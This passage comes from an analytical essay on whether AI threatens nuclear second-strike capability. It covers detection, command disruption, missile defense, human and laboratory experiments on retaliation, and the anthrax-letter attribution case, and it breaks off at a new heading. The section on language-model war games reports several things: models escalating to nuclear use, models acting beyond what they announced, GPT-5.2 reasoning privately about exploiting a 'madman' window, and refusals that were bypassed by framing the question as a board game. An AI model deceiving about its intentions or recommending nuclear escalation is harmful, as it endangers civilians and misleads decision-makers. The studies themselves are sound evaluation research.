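Lieber and Press agree that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation. Like Wohlstetter, they hold that a state has to keep working to make its forces survivable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, draws on another of their articles, from 2017, to argue that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This would not make the strike more likely to succeed, but it might make a government more willing to order it.

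### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Several writers now ask whether artificial intelligence could improve detection the way better guidance improved accuracy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in 2025 that deterrence will probably hold. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in 2026, they described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the victim's weapons, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defenses strong enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

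Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The ocean distorts that sound, and noise from ships mixes with it. Winter-Levy notes that submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help by combining faint clues from many instruments, including sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Pimpale adds that satellites using lasers at certain frequencies could detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Since these methods detect a submarine only briefly, he expects underwater drones to follow it afterwards.

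Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could find and track submarines soon. Drones are small, have little power and cannot easily communicate under water, and AI does not remove the limits on batteries or on how far signals travel through seawater. Monitoring even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. Submarine crews can also jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, or stay in home waters where their own navy protects them. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgment that submarines will remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

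From the 1960s to the 1980s, though, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods may recur, but he thinks an attacker would need to destroy every submarine at once, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

That standard is harder to meet against a large fleet than a small one. If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each submarine, it has a 60% chance of sinking all of ten at sea. Britain usually keeps one of its four submarines on patrol, so an attacker that could also destroy the others in port would have a 95% chance of eliminating the whole fleet. Smaller groups are therefore the first to lose their second strike if detection improves, and the fixed cost of a survivable force already puts them at a disadvantage.

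Mobile launchers, the trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Horowitz points out that a launcher's location is out of date by the time a missile arrives. If a truck can drive at 60 kilometers an hour and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometers, it takes about 100 warheads to cover everywhere the truck could be after 30 minutes, but only about 11 after 10 minutes. Trucks mostly keep to roads, which reduces both numbers, but flight time still matters as much as detection. Pimpale notes that missiles fired on a low path from submarines could travel 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes.

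He also notes that in peacetime Russia and China keep these trucks in garrisons, where they are easy targets, so a surprise attack would need to find only the few submarines at sea. Dispersing the trucks would protect them but might look like preparation for war.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. The command system is the most likely place for one failure to disable many weapons at once, and Wohlstetter already worried that an attacker might jam long-distance radio or destroy communication centers.

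Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that nuclear arsenals may resist AI partly because they are primitive. The weapons are not on any network, so an attacker can't hack them directly, and the missiles can run on technology from the 1950s. But Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. They add that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch, so an assassination could delay a response until someone else took over.

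An attacker wouldn't need to disable a command system permanently. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers it unrealistic to silence one entirely, since both people and equipment have many backups. But a strike on leaders might give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for surviving weapons. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response, whereas some missiles could land within 10. He doubts that hackers could take over a warning system but thinks they might confuse it or make officers distrust it.

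Governments can respond by authorizing more people to launch or by installing automatic launch systems, but these measures carry the same risk of a mistaken launch as when they are used to make a threat credible. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a press version of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, warns that states worried about their command systems may cut the number of steps before a launch. In 1983, one such step was Stanislav Petrov's review of a missile warning, which he doubted.

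### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defense lets an attacker strike first without destroying every enemy weapon, because it can intercept some of those launched in retaliation. Present defenses would help little. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have a 63% chance of stopping them all.

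Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine was still burning, before it released warheads and decoys. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile, would take more than 1,600 interceptors. The figure probably comes from a 2025 American Physical Society study, which estimated that countering ten such missiles fired in quick succession would take about 16,000.

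A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometers a second for two minutes can reach targets within 480 kilometers. A circle of that radius covers about one seven-hundredth of the Earth, so a constellation spread evenly around the planet needs about 700 interceptors to keep one within reach of any launch point, and 1,400 to keep two. If a faster-burning missile leaves only one minute, the reach halves and the number of interceptors needed quadruples.

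This arithmetic weakens the hope that AI will make defense cheap. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs \$1 million and an interceptor whose price AI has cut from \$10 million to \$100,000. If each missile required one interceptor, the defender would spend a tenth as much as the attacker. But if each required 1,600, the defender would have to spend \$160 million for every missile the attacker added at the same launch site. Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem because they are based near what they protect, but they have to deal with decoys.

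Space-based interceptors could help an attacker stop the missiles left after a first strike that destroyed most of an arsenal. Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors affordable for a superpower. If countering each missile takes 1,600 interceptors, 100,000 could counter around 60 missiles fired together from one area, or about 15 if the missiles burned fast enough to quadruple the requirement. Russia could launch far more than a few dozen missiles at full strength, but a few dozen could plausibly be all that survived a good first strike.

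A victim that expects missile defenses can retaliate by other means. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions torpedoes aimed at coastal cities, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled in beforehand. Goldstein and Salib describe an arsenal that would not need to reach the attacker, because setting off enough weapons in a remote place might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defense would not stop this, but the nuclear winter would also harm bystanders and the country that caused it, and other governments might do a lot to stop anyone from building such an arsenal.

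### How much faster research would help an attacker

Pimpale's larger argument is that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country far enough ahead could then build the satellites, missiles and interceptors together. He estimates that this would take two to five years once its lead was large enough.

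The financial data Pimpale cites do not quite support a tenfold cut in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales took 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% went to production. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by two thirds or more. Pimpale has reasons to expect some of that reduction, since engineers and inspectors account for part of production costs, and a satellite's star tracker, a camera that tells it which way it is pointing, can sell for over \$100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. He adds that research eventually slows to the speed at which people can run experiments.

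Faster research also helps forces hide. A Modern War Institute article on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence predicts that AI will speed up the old contest between hiding weapons and finding them without ending it. AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed or steer underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment.

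In an invented example, a country hides 100 launchers among 900 decoys, and its enemy has 500 warheads, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target. If the enemy can't tell launchers from decoys, it can fire at only half of the 1,000 possible targets, and 55 launchers survive on average. If AI lets it rule out nine tenths of the decoys, only 190 targets remain, and it can send two warheads at each, so one launcher survives on average. But if the software also mistakes two of the real launchers for decoys, the enemy never fires at them, and about three survive. Because a few such mistakes are enough to save some launchers, the enemy's software has to recognize launchers almost perfectly.

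Pimpale expects the country with better AI to win this contest anyway, because it can answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can devise a new one. Building more launchers helps only until the attacker can neutralize each one for less than it cost to build. The lagging country could try to close the gap in AI, perhaps by sabotaging its rival's projects. He considers a treaty less promising because the leader has little to gain from one.

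*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions for different countries. The United States would probably fail to disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might gradually lose its other sources of influence and be left with only nuclear threats. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. On this view, a secure second strike mainly gives a country more time, which is of little use if the country cannot catch up.

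### How sure an attacker has to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely heavily on leaders' doubt about such calculations. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it. No government can rehearse a first strike on a real opponent, and an AI system's confidence in its own predictions is not an independent check on them.

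Even a small doubt of this kind can deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from disarming its rival and lose 1,000 if the rival struck back, and the rival would certainly identify the attacker and retaliate with any weapons that survived. The attack is attractive only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1%. Against 100 independent launchers, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. A president who thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI system is wrong in a way that ruins the plan would therefore hold back, whatever result the system gives.

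The answer changes if the gain is 500, because the attacker will accept a risk of up to 33%. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is convincing for a government that wants to settle a territorial dispute and cannot bear to lose a city. It is weaker for one that expects to control most of the long-run future if it wins, or fears that its rival is about to gain that control. Lalwani says that a very rapid advance in AI could change the conclusion.

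Wohlstetter had already objected to relying on an attacker's doubts. An attacker can study the victim's forces for years and strike when it is least uncertain, while the victim has to be ready all the time. Wohlstetter complained that some military commentators were certain that deterrence would work merely because uncertainties existed. But he was describing an attacker planning around known weapons. An attacker relying on a new detection method must also guess whether the victim has secretly found a way around it.

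### Confidence and automation

Governments may react to a threat to their retaliatory forces long before anyone could destroy those forces. Pimpale expects them to enlarge their arsenals, leave less time for decisions and plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, despite the danger of false alarms.

Horowitz argues that the danger depends on how secure each state already feels. A state confident in its second strike has little reason to hand early warning or launch decisions to AI, since it has little need for the extra speed and AI would add new ways to fail. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders within minutes may accept the added chance of failure. He expects the risk to be greatest while a technology is new and people trust it too much. In experiments he cites, people monitoring a system did worse with a reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They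 missed problems the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when information that was certain to be right contradicted it.

The available cases fit fairly well with the idea that states automate more when they are less confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. North Korea, whose forces are much more exposed, announced the same year that a nuclear strike would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Russia fits less well because it has one of the two largest arsenals in the world, yet it reportedly keeps Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch authority if the leadership is cut off, and is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests that Russia may lean toward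 automation because its conventional forces are weaker than America's.

His other explanation is that autocratic rulers often distrust their own officers and may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Comparing the United States with North Korea cannot separate the two explanations, because the United States is a democracy with a secure force and North Korea is an autocracy with an exposed one. China is a more useful case. It is an autocracy, and by Wu's estimate its ability to retaliate after a first strike has been doubtful, yet in November 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans should control nuclear weapons. This counts somewhat against both explanations, though a public promise is easy to make and outsiders cannot easily check whether China's warning systems follow it.

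## Experiments on whether decision-makers retaliate and are restrained by threats

Exchange models estimate how many weapons would survive an attack, but someone would still have to decide to use them. The factor $w$ in the retaliation probability represents that decision. Researchers can't test how people would decide with real nuclear weapons, so they have surveyed the public, observed officials in war games, run experiments in which paid participants could attack or spare each other's earnings, and recently had language models make decisions for fictional nuclear powers.

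Most of these experiments test first use, the decision to use nuclear weapons before the other side has. Few show how the victim of such an attack would respond, and neither decision reliably predicts the other. Someone who would never start a nuclear war might still retaliate, and someone willing to bomb a weak enemy might see no point in revenge.

### What the American public would accept

Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether Americans had come to see using nuclear weapons and killing civilians as taboo. They distrusted polls about President Truman's decision in 1945 because Japan is now a firm ally and the hatreds of that war have faded, so the answers may not reveal what people would accept today (*Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, The National Interest). Instead, they gave participants a mock news article about a war with Iran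 that recreated the situation the United States faced before Hiroshima (Stanford News, 2017).

A majority of Americans surveyed put protecting American troops and achieving American war aims first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the conclusion that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use in wartime.

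Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the survey shows how much moral objections restrain people when they have little retaliation to fear. These objections did little to restrain most participants, which weakens the case that a norm would protect groups that can't retaliate.

People's willingness to kill millions to shorten a war in the Iran story doesn't show that $w$ is high, because they might not do the same to avenge their own cities. The killing in the story saved troops and helped win the war, but retaliation after a devastating attack might save nobody. To measure $w$, a survey would have to describe a country that has already lost its cities and ask respondents whether its submarines should fire.

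### War games with officials and analysts

The public doesn't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as the political scientist Reid Pauly pointed out in a Belfer Center talk, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) turned to what he considered better evidence, the declassified record of Cold War games in which senior American officials played through possible nuclear wars. The players decided against launching partly to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

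The first of these reasons is deterrence working as the theory predicts, because the players were possible attackers who took the chance of retaliation seriously. The other two reasons would apply even against an enemy with no nuclear weapons, so the games don't show how much of the restraint came from the threat. They also can't show that the players would behave the same way in a real war. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title has been an almost unqualified no, which is consistent with the games.

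Restraint also seems to depend on who makes the decisions. In the early 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, where Ellsberg and Wohlstetter worked, ran simulations known as the Cold War Games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists were not, though both groups worked in the same building on the same problem. If two groups of American analysts could differ this much, an adversary's estimate of $w$ must depend partly on a guess about what kind of person is in charge.

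### First-strike games in the laboratory

Economists have built games in which an attack costs a small amount of real money. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had two players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could deactivate the other. The victim then lost everything it had earned, faced much lower payoffs from then on, and could no longer deactivate the attacker. Every attack was therefore a perfect first strike ($s = 0$).

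Ellsberg's critical risk can be very low in such a game, even for players who wish each other no harm. If a player values peace at 100, striking first at 98, and being struck at 10, the critical risk is about 2%.

Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's terms, the motive was fear, not greed. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, found something similar with a game built to measure aggression without any clear incentive for it. Under certain circumstances, people paid to attack so they could protect what they had, although they would have been better off staying passive. A threat was enough to provoke them even when they had no good reason to expect anyone to carry it out.

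This supports Schelling's worry about surprise attack more than Gavin's doubts about it, at least among strangers who can't talk. These players attacked to disarm someone they feared. A secure second strike would have removed that reason, because attacking would no longer disarm anyone.

In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), the players instead bargain while power shifts from one to the other. The rising side makes an offer, and the declining side accepts it or fights. Then the rising side's chance of winning a fight increases, and they bargain again. Wars were rarer when the shift was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when the players could communicate or met repeatedly. High costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars in some conditions, depending on the rising side's first offer. So a large $L$ did restrain people who, like A in the earlier example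 of groups that grow at different rates, had a reason to attack early.

Victims in Abbink and de Haan's game can't strike back, so it doesn't test $w$. The closest laboratory evidence on $w$ comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject very low offers, although this costs them money and can't change the offer. Such rejections are a small-scale form of retaliation and suggest that a taste for revenge is common. But the sums are small, and the proposer can't hit back.

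### The first simulations with language models

Researchers can easily put the same language model through the same crisis hundreds of times. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2024 studies that established this method. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

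In the second, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models also failed to simulate meaningful differences between opponents.

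Payne, who teaches at King's College London, thought studies of this kind typically relied on single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning. In the newer work, models play against each other over many turns, researchers vary one feature of a scenario at a time and repeat each question, and some scenarios use real countries as the decision-makers. The models are also newer, but none of these studies repeats the 2024 comparison with experts on them.

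### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions were eight kinds of concession (up to complete surrender), a return to the starting line, eleven forms of non-nuclear pressure, and ten nuclear steps, from a vague announcement to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw these actions described in words, without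 numerical rankings.

The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got five points ahead won at once. The table counts both sides of each model's game against itself, so each model accounts for 14 sides.

| Share of sides that reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
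| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached limited nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Models backed off only by using less violence.

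Models chose all-out war less often than the table suggests. In Payne's game, each nuclear step had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three rungs higher, and the opponent did not know this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because accidents escalated lesser choices. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

The 95% figure counts every action from limited nuclear use upward, including two threats to strike cities, which rank above a small strike but involve no explosion. It is also a per-game figure, and the games averaged about 16 turns. A model with only a 6% chance of taking one of these actions on each turn would do so in about 63% of games of that length.

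### Whether the models responded to threats

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. After limited nuclear use or anything higher, it de-escalated 18% of the time by one of his counts and 14% by another. The 14% figure is 4 cases out of 28, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%. Payne also examined 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them.

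These figures measure whether threats make an opponent back down, which is much harder to achieve than deterrence. A threat to retaliate if the enemy uses nuclear weapons works as deterrence whenever the enemy doesn't use them, even if it keeps fighting exactly as before. Payne counts that case among the 73% of failures because the opponent maintained its level. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that real nuclear weapons also do little to help their owners coerce others. Payne himself suggests that the models treated nuclear weapons as tools for forcing a change.

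The same results are almost encouraging for deterrence when viewed from the victim's side. If a model hit by a nuclear strike rarely backs down, its opponent has good reason to expect a response. But attackers in these games escalated even though their victims were willing to fight on.

The scoring explains much of this. Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so his players compete for shares. If one side uses a nuclear weapon and the other responds in kind, territory stops moving, and the attacker ends up no worse off than if neither had fired, apart from the damage to its forces. As in the earlier case of groups that care only about shares, equal devastation is no punishment. Nuclear combat destroyed up to 70% of conventional forces in a turn, but the score did not count destroyed cities. The game ended in mutual destruction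 only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

The rules also limited the effect of nuclear threats until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Before then, a threat to destroy cities moved territory no more than a much milder nuclear threat. Payne included this rule to keep signaling distinct from use, but it makes his finding that credibility came through action less surprising.

Opponents responded to a model's apparent will to fight, much as theory predicts. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents believed it and escalated because they expected it not to respond. It lost all four of these games against other models, although it controlled 57% of the nuclear power. In the formula for $q$, the other models had in effect set $w$ near zero, so the size of its arsenal made no difference.

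High credibility on both sides didn't guarantee peace. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, but the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, credibility was just as high, but the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. One game of each can't establish a pattern, but the results fit the distinction between greed and fear, in which knowing what the other side will do helps only if neither wants to attack.

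A human would have found Claude's threats hard to interpret. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels, which run from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. An opponent who relied on its record at low levels would have underestimated it when the error was most dangerous. Other models exploited accidental escalations. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned privately that one had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think it unpredictable.

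### How much depends on the prompt

GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but six of its eight games with a deadline. It crossed into nuclear use 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

The last turn may explain this, because a reputation for restraint or retaliation is useless once the game is over. But the deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, according to the prompt, the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated would be annihilated. In another, defeat meant the execution or imprisonment of the country's leaders, and all options "must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the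 deadlines from the effect of the rest of the scenarios.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked each of nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win, that a launch would win at once, and that nobody could retaliate. It did not mention civilians. The country was losing in one version, even with its opponent in another, and sure to win without launching in the third. Each model answered 30 times per version in each language.

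Of the experiments on models, this one is closest to Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario, because the models had only moral reasons not to launch. In the version where launching was unnecessary, launch rates in English ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2.

Language made a large difference to the models that hesitated. When the contest was even, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English and 17% of the time in Japanese. When it was winning, the rates were 40% and 0%. Touchent then gave Sonnet an English prompt with an added instruction about which language to reason in. In the runs where it was winning, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English, up from 40% without the instruction, and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese.

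The winning Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English reasoning used moral words, and in 11 of 17 when it didn't. Touchent doesn't claim that the words caused the restraint, because a model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Changing which state made the decision and adding sentences to some versions produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The five choices in a crisis were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

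The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of the answers but threatened it much more often. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Several models appear in more than one study, sometimes in different versions, so their results can be compared across studies.

| Model | Nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios (share of answers) | Limited nuclear use or higher in Payne's games (share of sides) | Launches in Touchent's English scenarios when losing / even / winning |
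|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Under 2% | 64% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | Not tested | 100% / 100% / 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Under 2% | Not tested | 100% / 83% / 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 79% | 93% / 88% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet (versions 4.5, 4 and 4.6) | 0% | 86% | 97% / 93% / 40% |

Part of the gap comes from counting, since a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would produce at least one use in 28% of 16-turn games. Most of it must come from differences in setup, because GPT-5.2 went from almost never recommending nuclear use to almost always doing so. Touchent and Payne both built contests with a winner, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation without a score.

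None of the three studies varied only the chance of retaliation. Touchent's models never faced possible retaliation, whereas Payne's always did. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every one of Touchent's runs but used nuclear weapons in only 17% of Payne's open-ended games, so the threat of retaliation may have restrained it. But Touchent's scenario was also a final round, and GPT-5.2 always used nuclear weapons in Payne's games with a deadline, even though the opponent could strike back. The time limit could therefore explain the whole difference. A direct test would be to give one model the same crisis with a 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% chance of retaliation and check whether it stops launching once that chance passes roughly $G/(G+L)$.

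The country that a model advises also matters. Jensen and colleagues found that the average share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the decision-maker was North Korea, 20% when it was Pakistan, and about 10% when it was the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the rate by 8.3 points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

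Some of the difference between countries may be sensible. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of a sample of answers about China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But if a model draws on published doctrine, its answers partly repeat what governments have announced. Governments want their threats of retaliation to sound firm, so the model may overstate the $w$ of a state that is bluffing.

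### What a simulated game reveals about a real adviser

Payne rejects the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to act out the Cold War. Each model played both invented states and kept the same habits in each role. The three models also behaved very differently in identical circumstances, so the setting can't have dictated the outcome. He adds that none of the historical crises he had in mind ended in nuclear war, so a model that copied them should have been more careful.

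This shows that the models differ from one another, but the setting may still have affected the general level of violence. A prompt that rewards escalation could make all three models escalate more and still leave differences between them. Payne has a better argument, which draws on the tradition he works in. Schelling and Herman Kahn, who devised the original ladder of escalation, reasoned from invented cases because they had no nuclear wars to study. A simulation can run through thousands of such cases, and Payne thinks it is useful as long as researchers check where the models reason as people do and where they don't.

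The evidence on that check is so far thin and mostly unfavorable. Officials held back in Pauly's games, while models used or threatened nuclear weapons in nearly all of Payne's. However, the two sets of games had different rules. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks because no crisis has tested it hard enough. Sagan and Valentino's survey gives some support to the second explanation, at least for the public.

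Jensen and colleagues give other reasons for using multiple-choice questions. Fixed options let a researcher change one thing at a time, and military planners also give leaders a short list of options. To see what the list left out, they reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. Only one of the 40 alternatives they suggested included a nuclear element, and most resembled a listed option with conditions attached. In the arms control questions, all 14 alternatives were to cooperate if the other side did too. Models that favor conditional cooperation might also favor conditional threats, but the fixed choices couldn't show this.

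An AI adviser in real use would differ from the models in all of these experiments. Touchent reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but answered when the question was presented as a move in a board game. A government would presumably ask directly. It would also supply its own instructions, intelligence reports and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that any system configured this way needs its own testing.

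The adviser's role may stay small. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate, which is a reason to expect them to keep the decision. But Payne cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because they reduced human control. A government worried that nobody believes its $w$ might see that as an advantage.

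Even an adviser without authority could influence a decision through the options it puts first, and its advice may change each time someone asks. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. DeepSeek V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it had also given a non-nuclear one. An official who asked once would see only a single confident recommendation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not indicate caution. The study did not put the questions to human experts, so it is unknown whether a panel of them would be more consistent.

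## Cases in which the attacker was hard to identify

To retaliate, a victim must know whom to punish, as well as have the weapons and the will to do it. The factor $a$ in the retaliation probability, the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, got little attention during the Cold War because a large missile attack could have come from only a few countries. A germ or a computer intrusion can come from almost anyone. Real cases are too few and too different from one another to give a value for $a$, but they show how long victims took to find the source, how sure they were and whether punishment followed.

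### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in the early years of the case whether a foreign state, a terrorist organization or a lone American had sent them. That October, ABC News wrongly reported that the spores contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons program.

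By 2007, genetic tests in the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters had pointed to a single flask that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, had created and maintained. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the first letters. The investigation had taken over 600,000 working hours and more than 10,000 interviews on six continents.

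Investigators had meanwhile suspected the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, and their interest in him became widely known in August 2002. He had worked at the same laboratory, knew how to spread anthrax by mail and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. But he was taking the drug for an infection, and he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

The Justice Department's final conclusion was less certain than it claimed. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, since some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The council took no position on Ivins's guilt. The case against him also rested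 on other evidence, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing.

A made-up example shows why the flask mattered so much. Suppose the evidence fits the culprit and 1% of innocent people. Among 1,000 suspects, about ten innocent people match, so a suspect who matches has only a 9% chance of being the culprit. With 100 suspects the chance is 50%, and with ten it is 92%. Records of who can reach a dangerous material therefore help identify an attacker as much as better laboratory tests do.

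If the Justice Department was right, the attack came from inside the victim's own defense program, and any quick retaliation against another country would have hit an innocent one. Waiting is also dangerous because, in the earlier example of A and B, B could finish A off with a second attack if it still had weapons. If A needed six years to trace a flask, B would have plenty of time to do this.

### A state that the victim did identify

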